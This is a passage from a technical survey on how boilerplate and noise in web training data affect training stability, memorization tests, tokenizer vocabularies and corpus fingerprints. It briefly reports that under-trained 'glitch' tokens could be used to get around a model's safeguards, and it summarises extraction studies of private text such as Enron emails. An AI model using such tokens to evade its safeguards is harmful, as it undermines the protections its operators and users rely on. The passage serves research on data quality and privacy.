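Ru and colleagues saw no training runs fail, even with 20% noise. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the type of noise, since Ru and colleagues drew theirs from the whole vocabulary, which is the least dangerous choice. The noise was also in separate stretches of text rather than in the middle of real sentences. Model size probably matters just as much. Ru and colleagues' main models had 124 million parameters, and even a model four times that size trained without failing with 30% noise of the worst type. The two studies' results are compatible, since random tokens barely change the average loss of a small model, but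 some kinds can occasionally make a training run fail in a deep model without QK-layernorm.

### Repeated sequences in real training runs

Developers have traced some unstable training to particular text. The predecessor of OLMo 2, a family of open models, had sudden spikes in the loss and, more often, in the size of the gradient (the signal used to update the model's weights). *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that many of the batches where spikes occurred contained a short sequence repeated over and over.

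They therefore removed every document that repeated a sequence of up to 13 tokens so that 32 or more copies appeared in a row. The training program also checks for this pattern as it loads the data and ignores the loss on any chunk that still contains it. Gradient spikes became less frequent but didn't disappear, and a repeated sequence didn't always cause one.

*OLMo 2*'s training was much smoother overall, but the filter was only partly responsible. The developers made seven other changes to improve stability, including a new way of setting the initial weights and a version of the query and key rescaling that worked for Zhang and colleagues.

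The bridge story would pass this filter with all its residue, because its menu appears once on the page and the filter detects unbroken repetition, such as the same mark repeated dozens of times where an extractor has converted an empty table. Such repeated text is often residue, but most cleaning rules target other kinds.

The safeguard can also exclude text that researchers want the model to learn from. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added their own documents to *OLMo 2*'s training data. The program ignored 43 of the added chunks, from 18 documents, because each contained a repeated sequence. Two of the documents had only one chunk and appeared only once, so the model learned nothing from them.

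*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a 12-billion-parameter model built mainly for programming, reports a similar cause. Two loss spikes at the very start of training came from sequences with very few distinct tokens, such as one token repeated for all 8,192 positions. The developers removed every sample with fewer than 82 distinct tokens, about 1% of the sequence length.

The same report also describes long documents that contained exact copies of the same chunk. An accident of sorting put these copies at the same place in each of the 16 parts of the data. Every time training reached that place, the loss briefly dropped, as expected for text the model had already seen. The developers found no measurable effect on training and left the copies in. Repeating a normal passage doesn't seem to destabilize training the way repeating one token thousands of times does.

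Text that sets off a spike may be harmless at another point in training. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), on the Ling models, attributes spikes to particular combinations of data and the state of the optimizer, the part of the training program that turns gradients into weight changes. Short spikes did little harm, but long ones sometimes pushed benchmark scores close to the level of random guessing. When the Ling training system detects a spike, it skips the update and puts the same data back into a later batch at random. The developers report steady benchmark gains with this method, which wouldn't work if the text itself were always the problem.

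### How far random tokens resemble menus and notices

Zhang and colleagues chose noise made from a few distinct tokens because real noise often is too. A hash string, such as the image name in line 14 of the bridge story, contains only digits and a few letters. Random tokens are a reasonable substitute for hash strings and decoding errors, although on a real page these come in short bursts and aren't scattered through every sentence.

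Random tokens are a poor stand-in for menus and notices. A random token stays unpredictable however long training lasts. Even with only five possible tokens, a model can do no better than give each a probability of one-fifth, so every noise token adds a loss of about 1.6 nats. By contrast, once a model has trained on a cookie notice thousands of times, it can predict nearly every word after the first few, and the notice then has almost no effect on the weights. Real boilerplate also tends to sit in blocks at the top and bottom of a page, where it interrupts less of the article. The repetitive junk in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment is more like real boilerplate, and it did no damage.

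Teasers don't resemble either. They are real prose with new content on every page, and they stop mid-sentence. No experiment has tested them separately.

The evidence for waste is therefore strong, at least for text as messy as WET files. The evidence for damage to a model's abilities comes from data with an extreme share of varied junk, and the evidence for unstable training comes from random or endlessly repeated tokens. Ordinary menus and notices have not been shown to cause damage or instability.

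### Training a model to tolerate noise

Guo and colleagues mainly wanted to make models cope better with the noise that remains after cleaning. They added a short stage, which they call pre-pre-training, before normal training. In this stage, the model learns to predict sequences generated by 1,000 small, untrained recurrent neural networks with random weights. Recurrent networks are an older type of model that reads one token at a time and carries a summary forward. Their output here looks like noise, but each token depends on the ones before it, so the model has a pattern to learn.

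At one billion parameters, the extra stage used 65 million tokens. With 15% noise in the main training data, the model then reached the ordinary model's final loss with 49% fewer tokens of natural text. The smaller models gained almost nothing from purely random sequences, or from sequences that copied only the networks' statistics for one, two or three tokens at a time. The model apparently has to train on longer patterns to benefit.

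Much of this gain is unrelated to noise. In the 160-million-parameter models, the extra stage lowered the loss by 0.024 on clean data and by 0.057 with 50% noise, so nearly half of the larger gain appeared without noise. The billion-parameter runs were also very short, at about 1.6 billion tokens, and a head start helps most in a short run.

The attention scores suggest where the rest comes from. During noisy training, an ordinary model increasingly uses random tokens to predict other random tokens, even though there is nothing to learn from them. Models that had gone through the extra stage attended to such tokens more than ordinary models did at first, but soon attended to them less.

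Guo and colleagues also tested real noise. They used a 3-billion-parameter model to score FineWeb documents by how hard they were to predict, then trained separately on the easiest and hardest thirds. The extra stage helped with both, but more with the hardest third, which included bank branch details, a page for booking a casino as an event venue, and advertising. But this method tends to misclassify familiar boilerplate. A page that is mostly a common cookie notice is very easy to predict, so it would probably count as clean.

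## Does templated text cause memorization, or only look like it?

A model that completes a training passage word for word may have stored the passage, or it may have worked out the ending, as anyone could continue a list of numbers from 181. The difference matters because the two main worries about memorization are that a model might reveal private information or copy protected work. Completing a cookie notice does neither, but it can still count as memorization.

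### The exact-match test

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, gave a definition that several later studies adopted. A string $s$ is *extractable* with $k$ tokens of context if there is a string $p$, exactly $k$ tokens long, such that:

1. $p$ followed by $s$ appears in the training data.
2. The model outputs exactly $s$ when its prompt is $p$ and it uses greedy decoding, which means always choosing the most probable next token.

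In their tests, $s$ was 50 tokens long, or about 25 words. They mainly studied GPT-Neo, a family of models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. Its training data was the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of web pages, books, code and other text. They deliberately chose many heavily repeated sequences, so their percentages are much higher than for typical text. Extraction increased with three things:

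- **Model size.** A model ten times larger completed another 19% of the sequences.
- **Repetition.** The share of extractable sequences rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies, from 2 copies to about 900.
- **Prefix length.** The largest model completed 33% of the sequences after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450.

The last result affects privacy and copyright differently. Someone looking for a stranger's address rarely has the 450 tokens that come before it, but a publisher checking for copies of a book has the whole text.

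Carlini and colleagues tested whether the models were only good at guessing by giving the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the sequences, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. The sequences GPT-2 completed were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases, so GPT-Neo had probably memorized most of what it completed.

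Greedy decoding also misses some stored text. If a model gives an ending a 5% chance, greedy decoding may never produce it, but 100 random samples have a 99.4% chance ($1-0.95^{100}$) of including it at least once. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) reports that greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the examples in a set of Enron emails from a 2.8-billion-parameter model, while repeated sampling extracted up to 9.04%. A low score on the exact-match test is therefore weak evidence that private text is safe from someone who can prompt the model many times.

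### What happened when researchers removed the copies

The best-known evidence against repeated text is in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, by Lee, Ippolito and colleagues at Google and the University of Pennsylvania. They searched four datasets, including C4, for long repeated passages using a *suffix array*, an alphabetical list of all the endings of a text. For the word "banana", the list is "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na", "nana". Alphabetical order puts endings that start with the same string next to each other, as with "ana" and "anana", so a program can find every repeat by reading down the list once.

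Repeated passages of at least 50 tokens made up 7.18% of the tokens in C4 and 19.4% of those in RealNews, a collection of news articles. One 61-word passage of filler about wedding designs appeared 61,036 times in C4. C4's rule against repeats compares three sentences at a time, so it may have missed this passage because it has only two.

Lee and colleagues then trained three 1.5-billion-parameter models, each on a different version of C4. Each model generated 100,000 texts without a prompt. The table shows the share of generated tokens that belonged to a run of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data.

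| Training data | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Near-duplicate pages removed with MinHash | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Repeated passages removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

Either kind of deduplication cut copying by a factor of ten or more after one pass through the training data. This is strong evidence that repetition causes copying, because the researchers changed the data and trained new models on it.

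The experiment doesn't show how much of the copied text mattered, because Lee and colleagues did not separate phone numbers from common phrases. Much of the copied text they read seemed fairly innocuous. Deduplication also doesn't remove a private address that appears only once. It reduces the copying of widely repeated copyrighted passages, but credits often recur across documents too, so a program may delete a credit and leave the work it belongs to.

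### Copies that deduplication misses

Carlini and colleagues later tested the same three models on sequences that had been common in the original C4. For sequences with fewer than 35 copies, removing repeated passages lowered the extractable share from 3.6% to 1.2%. It didn't help for sequences with more than about 100 copies, probably because some variants had escaped removal.

Small amounts of leftover repetition can matter. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found that the rate at which models regenerate a sequence rises faster than the number of copies in the training data.

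Exact matching is especially likely to miss templated text. If a publisher uses one long cookie notice on all its newspaper sites and inserts each newspaper's name every 40 tokens, no two sites share an unbroken run of 50 tokens. A model trained on those sites is still trained on almost the same notice each time.

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, tested whether such near-copies together increase memorization. They inserted made-up 100-token passages into 100 books, ten versions of one passage per book, and further trained an existing 1.3-billion-parameter model on those books. They then used the model's loss to try to tell which passages it had been trained on. The score below is the chance that their test ranks a passage from the training data above a new one, so guessing gives 0.5.

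| What the book contained | Score |
|---|---|
| One copy | 0.59 |
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| Ten versions, 4 tokens replaced in each | 0.87 |
| Ten versions, 32 tokens replaced in each | 0.68 |

The near-copies with four tokens replaced kept about 90% of the effect of exact repetition on memorization. Four replacements were enough to evade a search for 50-token repeats when Shilov and colleagues spread them evenly. Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026), which covers a later version of the work, reports that near-copies with 10% of their text changed keep 60 to 80% of the effect.

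In the Pile, almost 30% of repeated sequences had at least one near-copy that differed by four tokens or fewer, so a count of exact copies understates how often a template appears in the training data. This matters for privacy because an address reposted on several sites with small changes could be easier to extract from a model than its number of exact copies suggests.

The Pythia family of open models includes some trained on the Pile and others trained on a deduplicated copy of it. According to *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023), the models trained on the deduplicated copy memorized only slightly less, though they trained on that smaller dataset one and a half times, which may have offset some of the benefit of deduplication.

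### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, argue that exact-match tests combine three different things. They studied the deduplicated Pythia models, using 32 tokens of context and an exact match on the next 32. They put every memorized sequence in one of three groups:

- *Recitation* covers sequences with at least six copies in the data, such as licences and Bible verses.
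- *Reconstruction* covers sequences that follow a simple pattern, which a model could complete even if it had never seen them.
- *Recollection* covers everything else, meaning rare sequences with no such pattern.

They chose six copies because perplexity distinguished memorized from unmemorized text best at that point and much less well for highly duplicated text.

To detect reconstruction, a program splits a sequence into pieces and looks for a cycle. In "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3", the program converts the codes to ordinary numbers (241, 242 and 243) and tries cycles of different lengths. With a cycle of four pieces, the first position holds 23, 24 and 25, the second holds colons, the third holds 241, 242 and 243, and the fourth holds commas. A sequence counts as *incrementing* if the numbers in at least one position go up or down in equal steps and every other position either does the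 same or stays constant. It counts as *repeating* if every position stays constant.

The percentages below come from the paper's counts.

| Parameters | Memorized sequences | Recited | Reconstructed | Recollected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 411,448 | 88.1% | 7.4% | 4.5% |
| 1 billion | 1,032,872 | 85.0% | 4.8% | 10.2% |
| 6.9 billion | 1,680,296 | 84.3% | 3.2% | 12.5% |
| 12 billion | 1,871,216 | 83.7% | 2.9% | 13.3% |

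(For the largest model, the paper prints 84.56%, 4.10% and 11.34%, which don't match its counts. It also reports a sudden rise in reconstruction late in training, but the counts show no such rise.)

The 3% figure understates how much memorized text is templated, because the program looks for only two kinds of pattern. It would miss a cookie notice with a changing company name, or a share count that goes from 57 to 203. Most web boilerplate is instead classed as recitation. Prashanth and colleagues list it among the main kinds of recited prose, and their examples include a blog's description of itself, which has 52 copies. Recited code includes a site's navigation links, which have thousands of copies. They also found that much of the recollected code follows templates that their program didn't recognise.

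There is good evidence that a model can complete a template it never stored when the template involves counting or simple repetition. For menus and notices, the results agree with Lee and colleagues' experiment, since these texts appear many times in training data and models memorize them.

Prashanth and colleagues suggest that copyright owners may care most about recitation, because people often quote the same passages from popular books, while privacy depends more on recollection. From the smallest model to the largest, the number of recollected sequences rose 13.5-fold, while the number of recited ones rose 4.3-fold. The growth in memorized rare text is the more worrying result for privacy, even though most memorized text is common.

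Two of their findings fit less well with the earlier studies. Once a sequence had more than five copies, further copies hardly affected their prediction of whether the model would memorize it, while Carlini and colleagues found an increase up to about 900 copies. But the prediction also used perplexity, which falls the more often a model trains on a text, so perplexity may have accounted for part of the effect of extra copies. The second finding is that rare sequences were no more likely to be memorized if they had many close variants. Shilov and colleagues measured loss, which can fall when a model learns most of a template. An exact match also requires the right words in the template's slots, and variants with different words there may make an exact match less likely.

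### A cookie notice and a private address

Suppose a training set contains a 100-token cookie notice 50,000 times and a 100-token passage with someone's home address once. A tester gives a model trained on this set the first half of each text.

If the model completes both the notice and the address exactly, each adds one to the count of memorized sequences, but only the address is a privacy problem. If the model writes "our site" instead of "this site" in the notice and leaves out a comma in the address, neither counts as memorized, even though anyone could still use the address to find the house.

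Classifying by number of copies would label the notice as recited and the address as recollected. *Counterfactual memorization* instead compares models trained with and without a particular sequence. The notice scores near zero because removing one copy leaves the other 49,999 in the training data. The address gets a high score because a model trained without it should be unable to complete it.

A model can memorize the notice and still have a near-zero score, because its memorization doesn't depend on any particular page. A model trained without any of the 50,000 copies would probably fail to reproduce the notice.

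### Recent attempts to set common text aside

Few measurements from 2025 and 2026 are meant to separate common text from other memorized text, and neither of the two below counts web boilerplate separately. *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) still calls distinguishing memorization from generalization an important research problem.

Counterfactual tests require a new model for each sequence, which is far too expensive for a large corpus. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a cheaper test that uses only the finished model. A sequence counts as memorized if

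$$P(s\mid p)>m \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{P(s\mid p)}{P(s)}>n.$$

The first condition requires the ending $s$ to be likely after its own beginning $p$. For the second, they estimate $P(s)$ by averaging the probability of $s$ after 5,000 random passages from the training data. An ending such as "United States of America" is fairly likely after many passages, so its ratio is low. They set $n$ separately for each model, using endings known to be easy to predict.

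In the largest LLaMA and OPT models, 55 to 90% of the sequences that met the first condition failed the second. The share was around 40% even for a set of sequences that each appear only once in the Pile. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that earlier tests may have overstated memorization. In 50 cases where retraining a small model was feasible, their ratio had a correlation of 0.71 with counterfactual memorization, which is good but still allows many individual errors.

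The method works better for common names than for notices. Suppose one random passage in 10,000 ends with the first half of the cookie notice, and the model then gives the second half a probability of 0.9. If the second half is almost impossible elsewhere, its average probability is about 0.00009. The ratio of the two probabilities is then about 10,000, so the notice will probably count as memorized. The researchers' examples support this, since their high-scoring sequences, especially the longer ones, look more like artifacts than natural text.

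For privacy, the test helps rule out cases where a model has only guessed a famous name. For copyright, Tiwari and colleagues hope it will filter out generic wording that nobody can own. But a much-quoted line from a novel may also be likely in many contexts and can still be under copyright.

In *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025), Ghosh, Das and colleagues used a second model for comparison, as Carlini and colleagues had done with GPT-2. They took 10,000 sequences that a one-billion-parameter Pythia model had memorized and gave the beginning of each to OLMo-1B, which was trained on Dolma instead of the Pile. OLMo-1B completed 52.39% of them with at least 90% accuracy. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that these sequences are predictable from context.

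Their examples show why that doesn't always follow. Some are easy patterns, such as a list of consecutive dates. But one is a script tag with a long hash string that no model could predict from context, and both models completed it perfectly. The tag is common, so both had presumably seen it on many pages and stored it. The 52.39% therefore includes both text that a model can work out and leftover page text that appears in both datasets.

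Ghosh and colleagues also report that the memorized strings they inspected contained no privacy-sensitive personal information. One of their examples is a software licence with a developer's name and email address, though these details are not really secret. This is reassuring about typical memorized text, but a small set of examples could easily leave out a rare address.

### The same pattern with different words

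*Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (Shaib, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) studies a looser kind of repetition, the *syntactic template*, which is a sequence of parts of speech that recurs in a set of texts. For example, "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" have the same sequence: article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun. Most such templates are common patterns in ordinary prose and are unrelated to web pages.

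About three-quarters of the syntactic templates in the output of OLMo-7B, an open model, were among the most common in a 10-billion-token sample of its pretraining data, compared with about a third of randomly chosen sequences that weren't templates. The model seems to have learned these patterns in pretraining, before any training to follow instructions.

Shaib and colleagues then repeated the memorization test with a looser standard that let the words differ as long as their parts of speech matched. They used some of the most common 100-token sequences in Dolma. The model reproduced 5.3% exactly and 6.4% by part of speech. Exact copies also count under the looser standard, so about 1.1% were near-copies that the usual test misses. Because the sequences were so common, the figures are probably a poor guide to rare passages.

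One near-copy came from a page about commercial property. The original gave an average industrial rent of $5.94 per square foot, and the model wrote the same sentence with $13.92. In another, "account owner" became "account proprietor". The first case resembles a web template with a slot for a number, because the model had learned the sentence but not the value in it.

For copyright, the looser test can find passages that stay close to the original after a few words have been swapped for synonyms. For privacy, a model that gives a wrong value hasn't revealed the real one, but the wrong value can still do harm. For example, a model that has learned the layout of a contact page could put a real person's name next to somebody else's address.

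## Traces of leftover text in vocabularies and outputs

Leftover text can affect a model before training begins. Developers first set the model's vocabulary, the list of tokens it can take as input or produce as output, using a program that counts strings in a sample of text. If the sample has enough copies of a page template, part of the template becomes a token. Researchers can then search the vocabulary for signs of what the sample contained, even if the developer never released the sample.

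### How a row of buttons becomes a token

Most models use *byte-pair encoding* (BPE), which builds a vocabulary in three steps:

1. The program splits the sample into words, usually at spaces, and splits each word into single bytes.
2. It finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens inside words and merges the pair into a new token.
3. It repeats the second step until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size.

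The finished tokenizer applies the same merges to any new text. BPE considers only how often text appears, so ten thousand copies from one site's template count as much as ten thousand from different writers.

*SolidGoldMagikarp II* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) reports a family of five strings among the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary: "reportprint", "embedreportprint", "cloneembedreportprint", "rawdownload" and "rawdownloadcloneembedreportprint". The longest looks like six button labels run together (raw, download, clone, embed, report, print). Pastebin, a site for sharing text and code, used buttons like these, so it is the likely source, though this is an inference from the words themselves.

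BPE could join the button labels only because the extractor put no spaces between them. With spaces, they would have been six ordinary words, and no merge could have combined them. Without spaces, the row was one long word that recurred on page after page. GPT-2 numbers its tokens in the order the merges created them, and "reportprint" is number 30,897 and "embedreportprint" is 30,898, as one would expect if the shorter string almost never appeared without the longer one.

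A follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp III* (2023), traces other odd tokens to web pages. "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" and "inventoryQuantity" match product data in the HTML of an online shop. "largeDownload" probably comes from academic sites where "View large" and "Download slide" ran together. Five tokens are repetitions of "ÃÂ" of different lengths, which looks like the same kind of decoding error as "townâ€™s" in the bridge story. At least one odd token, "SolidGoldMagikarp", is a Reddit username rather than leftover page text.

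The menu in the bridge story would leave no such trace, because it has spaces between its items. Strange tokens therefore reveal only some kinds of leftover text, and a vocabulary without them may still come from a sample that contained leftover text.

### Tokens that a model barely trains on

A model represents each token as a list of numbers called an *embedding*, which training adjusts when the token appears. If developers build the vocabulary from raw text and then clean the text before training, a token made from a template may never appear in the training data. Its embedding then carries almost no information about the string, and the model can behave oddly when a user types that string.

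Rumbelow and Watkins gave three models examples of strings being repeated and then asked them to repeat 85 unusual tokens. The smallest version of GPT-2 repeated 21% of them, the largest version 51%, and GPT-J, a later model with the same vocabulary, 20%. All three repeated at least 82% of ordinary words and at least 89% of nonsense strings. Nonsense strings are easier to repeat than the unusual tokens because the tokenizer breaks nonsense into short, common pieces. When they asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat "GoldMagikarp", one answer was "You said 'slaught'."

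Tokens can also go unused without any cleaning, because BPE keeps the shorter tokens it made on the way to a longer one. If "embedreportprint" appears only inside the full row of buttons, the tokenizer always uses the longest token and the shorter one goes unused, even if every page stays in the training data. The evidence from GPT-2 fits this explanation. Odd tokens tend to have embeddings far from the average, and Rumbelow and Watkins list the 20 farthest in the largest version of GPT-2. The list includes "rawdownload", "reportprint" and "embedreportprint", but not the full string. OpenAI never released GPT-2's training text, so nobody outside the company can check whether cleaning also played a part.

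### How common under-trained tokens are

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed an automatic search for such tokens:

1. They turn each token into text and tokenize that text again. If the result is a different token, ordinary text can never produce the original one, so they list it separately.
2. They rank the remaining tokens by how little training seems to have affected their embeddings.
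3. They take the top 2% and prompt the model to repeat each one. A token counts as under-trained if the model never gives it a probability of 1% or more.

The second step depends on the model's design. Most models have separate embeddings for reading and writing tokens, and many training programs shrink all weights slightly at each step. When both are true, the reading embedding of an unused token ends up close to zero, so its length is enough to identify the token.

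Some models use the same embeddings for both purposes. At every position, training lowers the probability of all the tokens that didn't come next, which pushes the embeddings of unused tokens in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average the embeddings of tokens known to be unused, such as placeholders, to get a reference $u$. They then measure how far the direction of each embedding $e$ is from it:

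$$1-\frac{e\cdot u}{\lVert e\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert}.$$

A value near zero suggests an unused token.

They checked the method on OLMo, whose training data is public, and found that the measures closely tracked how often each token appeared in that data. When they prompted the model with all 49,575 eligible tokens, 191 counted as under-trained. Testing only the top 2% of tokens ranked by the measures would have found 175 of these, or about 92%.

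The table below shows some of their results. The last column is the confirmed number as a share of the vocabulary.

| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed under-trained | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 200 | 0.40% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 10 | 0.02% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 178 | 0.35% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 | 1.23% |
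| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 | 1.62% |

Land and Bartolo give a typical range of 0.1 to 1%. The figure for Qwen is probably too low, because 83% of the tokens they tested were under-trained, which suggests there were more below the 2% cut-off.

A mismatch between the text used to build the vocabulary and the text used to train the model seems to be a major cause of under-trained tokens. GPT-NeoX and OLMo use the same tokenizer, built from the Pile. GPT-NeoX was also trained on the Pile and has 10 under-trained tokens, while OLMo was trained on different data and has 178.

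Most of the examples are something other than web page residue, such as fragments of long foreign words, unusual punctuation or names from computer code. StarCoder2's tokenizer data is public, so Land and Bartolo could find the sources of its tokens. Several tokens each came from a single document. One such document was a demonstration of long variable names that repeated a string of dummy Latin. Land and Bartolo suggest limiting how much one document can add to the count for a merge.

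*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a much higher total of 7,895 problem tokens across three vocabularies, or 4.3% of the tokens. But the researchers counted a token as a problem if a model failed to repeat it, spell it or give its length. Language models often miscount letters in familiar words too, so this total probably includes many well-trained tokens.

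Each unused token does little direct harm, since it only takes a place that a more useful one could have had. Land and Bartolo also warn that someone could use such tokens to get around a model's safeguards. They recommend building the vocabulary from text that represents the training data and has been processed in the same way. It would therefore be better to clean the text before the vocabulary is fixed than after. The problem has continued in newer models. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (Willison, 2025) describes a token, " Nameeee", that DeepSeek's models wrongly treated sometimes as an emoji and sometimes as a mathematical expression.

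### What GPT-4o's vocabulary suggests about its data

Chinese has no spaces between words, so BPE can merge whole phrases, including advertising slogans, into single tokens. In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied these tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary, which OpenAI also used for several later models. Six experts labelled the tokens with more than two Chinese characters and classed 773 of them (46.6%) as polluted, including 459 about online gambling and 219 about pornography. The vocabulary of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had no polluted tokens.

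GPT-4o repeated 96.0% of normal Chinese tokens correctly but only 54.2% of the polluted ones. GPT-4 Turbo, which uses the older vocabulary, repeated both kinds without error. GPT-4o's trouble with the polluted phrases therefore comes from having a single token for each, not from the phrases being hard to repeat.

Some of this text may have reached the sample as leftover text on ordinary pages. One news page from mC4, a multilingual corpus, had normal text in the middle but was full of gambling phrases at the beginning and end. One phrase that is a token in GPT-4o's vocabulary appeared 67 times on the page.

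Zhang and colleagues then tried to estimate how much polluted text GPT-4o's training data contained. BPE merges frequent pairs first, so tokens with lower numbers are usually more common. They trained tokenizers on public corpora and plotted each token's frequency against its number on logarithmic scales. The points lay between two roughly straight lines, which gave a likely range of frequencies for any token number. The name of a Japanese adult film performer is token 185,946 in GPT-4o's vocabulary. From this token and three related ones, they estimated that pages related to the performer made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data.

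This is an inference about undisclosed data, and Zhang and colleagues say they have no ground truth for it. They tested the method on public corpora, but those tests can't show whether OpenAI built the vocabulary from the same text it used for training. GPT-4o's failures are a reason to doubt the inference. If 0.5% of the Chinese training text had been about this performer, the name should have appeared often enough in training for the model to handle it. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that the failures occur because the phrases were common in pretraining but missing from later stages. If OpenAI removed the pages after building the vocabulary, the 0.5% would apply only to the text used to build the vocabulary.

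In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) looks for traces of training text in a model's output weights. The method finds groups of tokens whose weights point in similar directions. Without running the model, it recovered a known problem token in GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model. In Gemma 2, the most tightly clustered group consists of English words in pre-nineteenth-century spellings, with the long "s" that looks like an "f". Miyashita infers that Google trained Gemma on a substantial volume of old documents.

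The cluster may instead exist because old spellings were common in the text used to build the vocabulary but rare in the training data. Land and Bartolo found that many tokens with a long "s" were under-trained in the first Gemma models, and the embeddings of under-trained tokens tend to point in the same direction.

### Measuring pollution in open Chinese corpora

In *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) adapted the earlier group's approach to audit open corpora directly. They take a small sample of a corpus, train a BPE tokenizer on it and count the resulting tokens. A language model then sorts the tokens into categories using web search results. In one test, a 0.25% sample gave category shares with a relative error of 4.25% and took about 1/148 of the time needed for the full corpus.

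Among 11 open corpora, polluted tokens made up 83.38% of the count in OSCAR, 25.41% in mC4 and 4.95% in HPLT. Five corpora that relied on trusted sources, Chinese-specific collection or quality filters were all below 1%. This is fairly good evidence that careful selection and cleaning reduce pollution, although the corpora also started from different sources.

The audit also covered one Chinese Common Crawl snapshot per year:

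| Year | Polluted | Adult content | Gambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 35.35% | 24.73% | 5.31% |
| 2022 | 61.87% | 54.53% | 1.05% |
| 2023 | 62.90% | 55.86% | 0.54% |
| 2024 | 34.83% | 28.01% | 1.48% |
| 2025 | 38.01% | 30.53% | 0.74% |
| 2026 | 79.52% | 68.72% | 0.21% |

The audit counts only tokens with at least three Chinese characters, so these figures are not shares of pages or of all text. Most ordinary Chinese words have one or two characters, so repeated slogans weigh far more here than they would in a count of all words. The audit also defines pollution broadly, including "watch online", the name of the popular game *Honor of Kings* and sentence fragments with no clear meaning. The large swings between years may partly reflect which sites the crawler visited.

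A fixed list of banned phrases would probably miss most of this text, because 96.4% of the 106,671 polluted tokens in the 11 corpora appeared in only one corpus.

Similar phrases have appeared in model output. Zhang and colleagues cite users of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, who reported that it inserted Chinese gambling phrases while editing code. Training data is a plausible source, but these reports don't establish the cause.

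### T5's missing brackets

Removing text can also leave a trace. C4's rules discard any page with a curly bracket, and Google built the vocabulary of T5, the model it made C4 for, mainly from C4. As a result, T5's vocabulary contains no curly brackets. GPT-2's tokenizer can represent a missing character as bytes, but T5's replaces it with an "unknown" marker. T5 therefore receives the same input for an opening curly bracket as for a closing one, and it can't output either. A developer who wants T5 to produce C or Java code has to add the brackets to the vocabulary and train the model to use them.

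Cleaning a corpus before building the vocabulary avoids unused tokens, but it can remove characters the model will need later. The explanation is more certain for T5 than for GPT-4o, because Google published C4's cleaning rules and T5's vocabulary.

Land and Bartolo found a smaller gap in StarCoder2, whose vocabulary lacks one of the bytes that UTF-8 text can contain. The tokenizer replaces that byte with the end-of-document marker.

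### Telling corpora apart

Cleaning choices also leave patterns that cannot be detected from any single token. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, trained a 160-million-parameter model to identify which corpus a text came from. Although C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb all consist of filtered and deduplicated Common Crawl pages, the classifier identified the correct corpus 74.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guessing.

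People were much worse at this than the classifier. Two machine learning researchers studied examples from C4 and FineWeb, then sorted 100 new texts by corpus. They averaged 63% accuracy, compared with about 87% for the classifier on the same two corpora and 50% for guessing.

Mansour and Heckel changed the C4 and FineWeb texts in several ways and trained a new classifier on each version:

| Version of the text | Accuracy |
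|---|---|
| Original | 87.4% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o mini, sentence by sentence | 83.2% |
| Rewritten more freely | 79.5% |
| Line breaks, list markers and other formatting removed | 72.4% |
| Rewritten with as little formatting as possible | 66.0% |
| Word counts only, with a simpler classifier | 63.5% |

The classifier clearly uses formatting, since removing it lowered accuracy by 15 points. But accuracy was still well above chance, so the corpora must also differ in wording or subject matter.

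Some of the formatting differences come from text extractors and rules for filtering lines. DCLM was the easiest corpus to recognise, with at least 97% accuracy against any other, and Mansour and Heckel note that its extractor, resiliparse, often put line breaks between sentences. C4 and the Common Crawl part of Dolma were the hardest pair to separate, at 69.4% accuracy, possibly because both were cleaned with C4's rule about punctuation at the ends of lines.

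Models reproduce these marks in their output. Mansour and Heckel generated 8,192 texts from each of three models, one trained only on RefinedWeb, one only on DCLM and one only on FineWeb-Edu, starting each text from a single token. A classifier trained only on the original corpora identified the source of 89.2% of the generated texts, compared with 89.8% of real ones.

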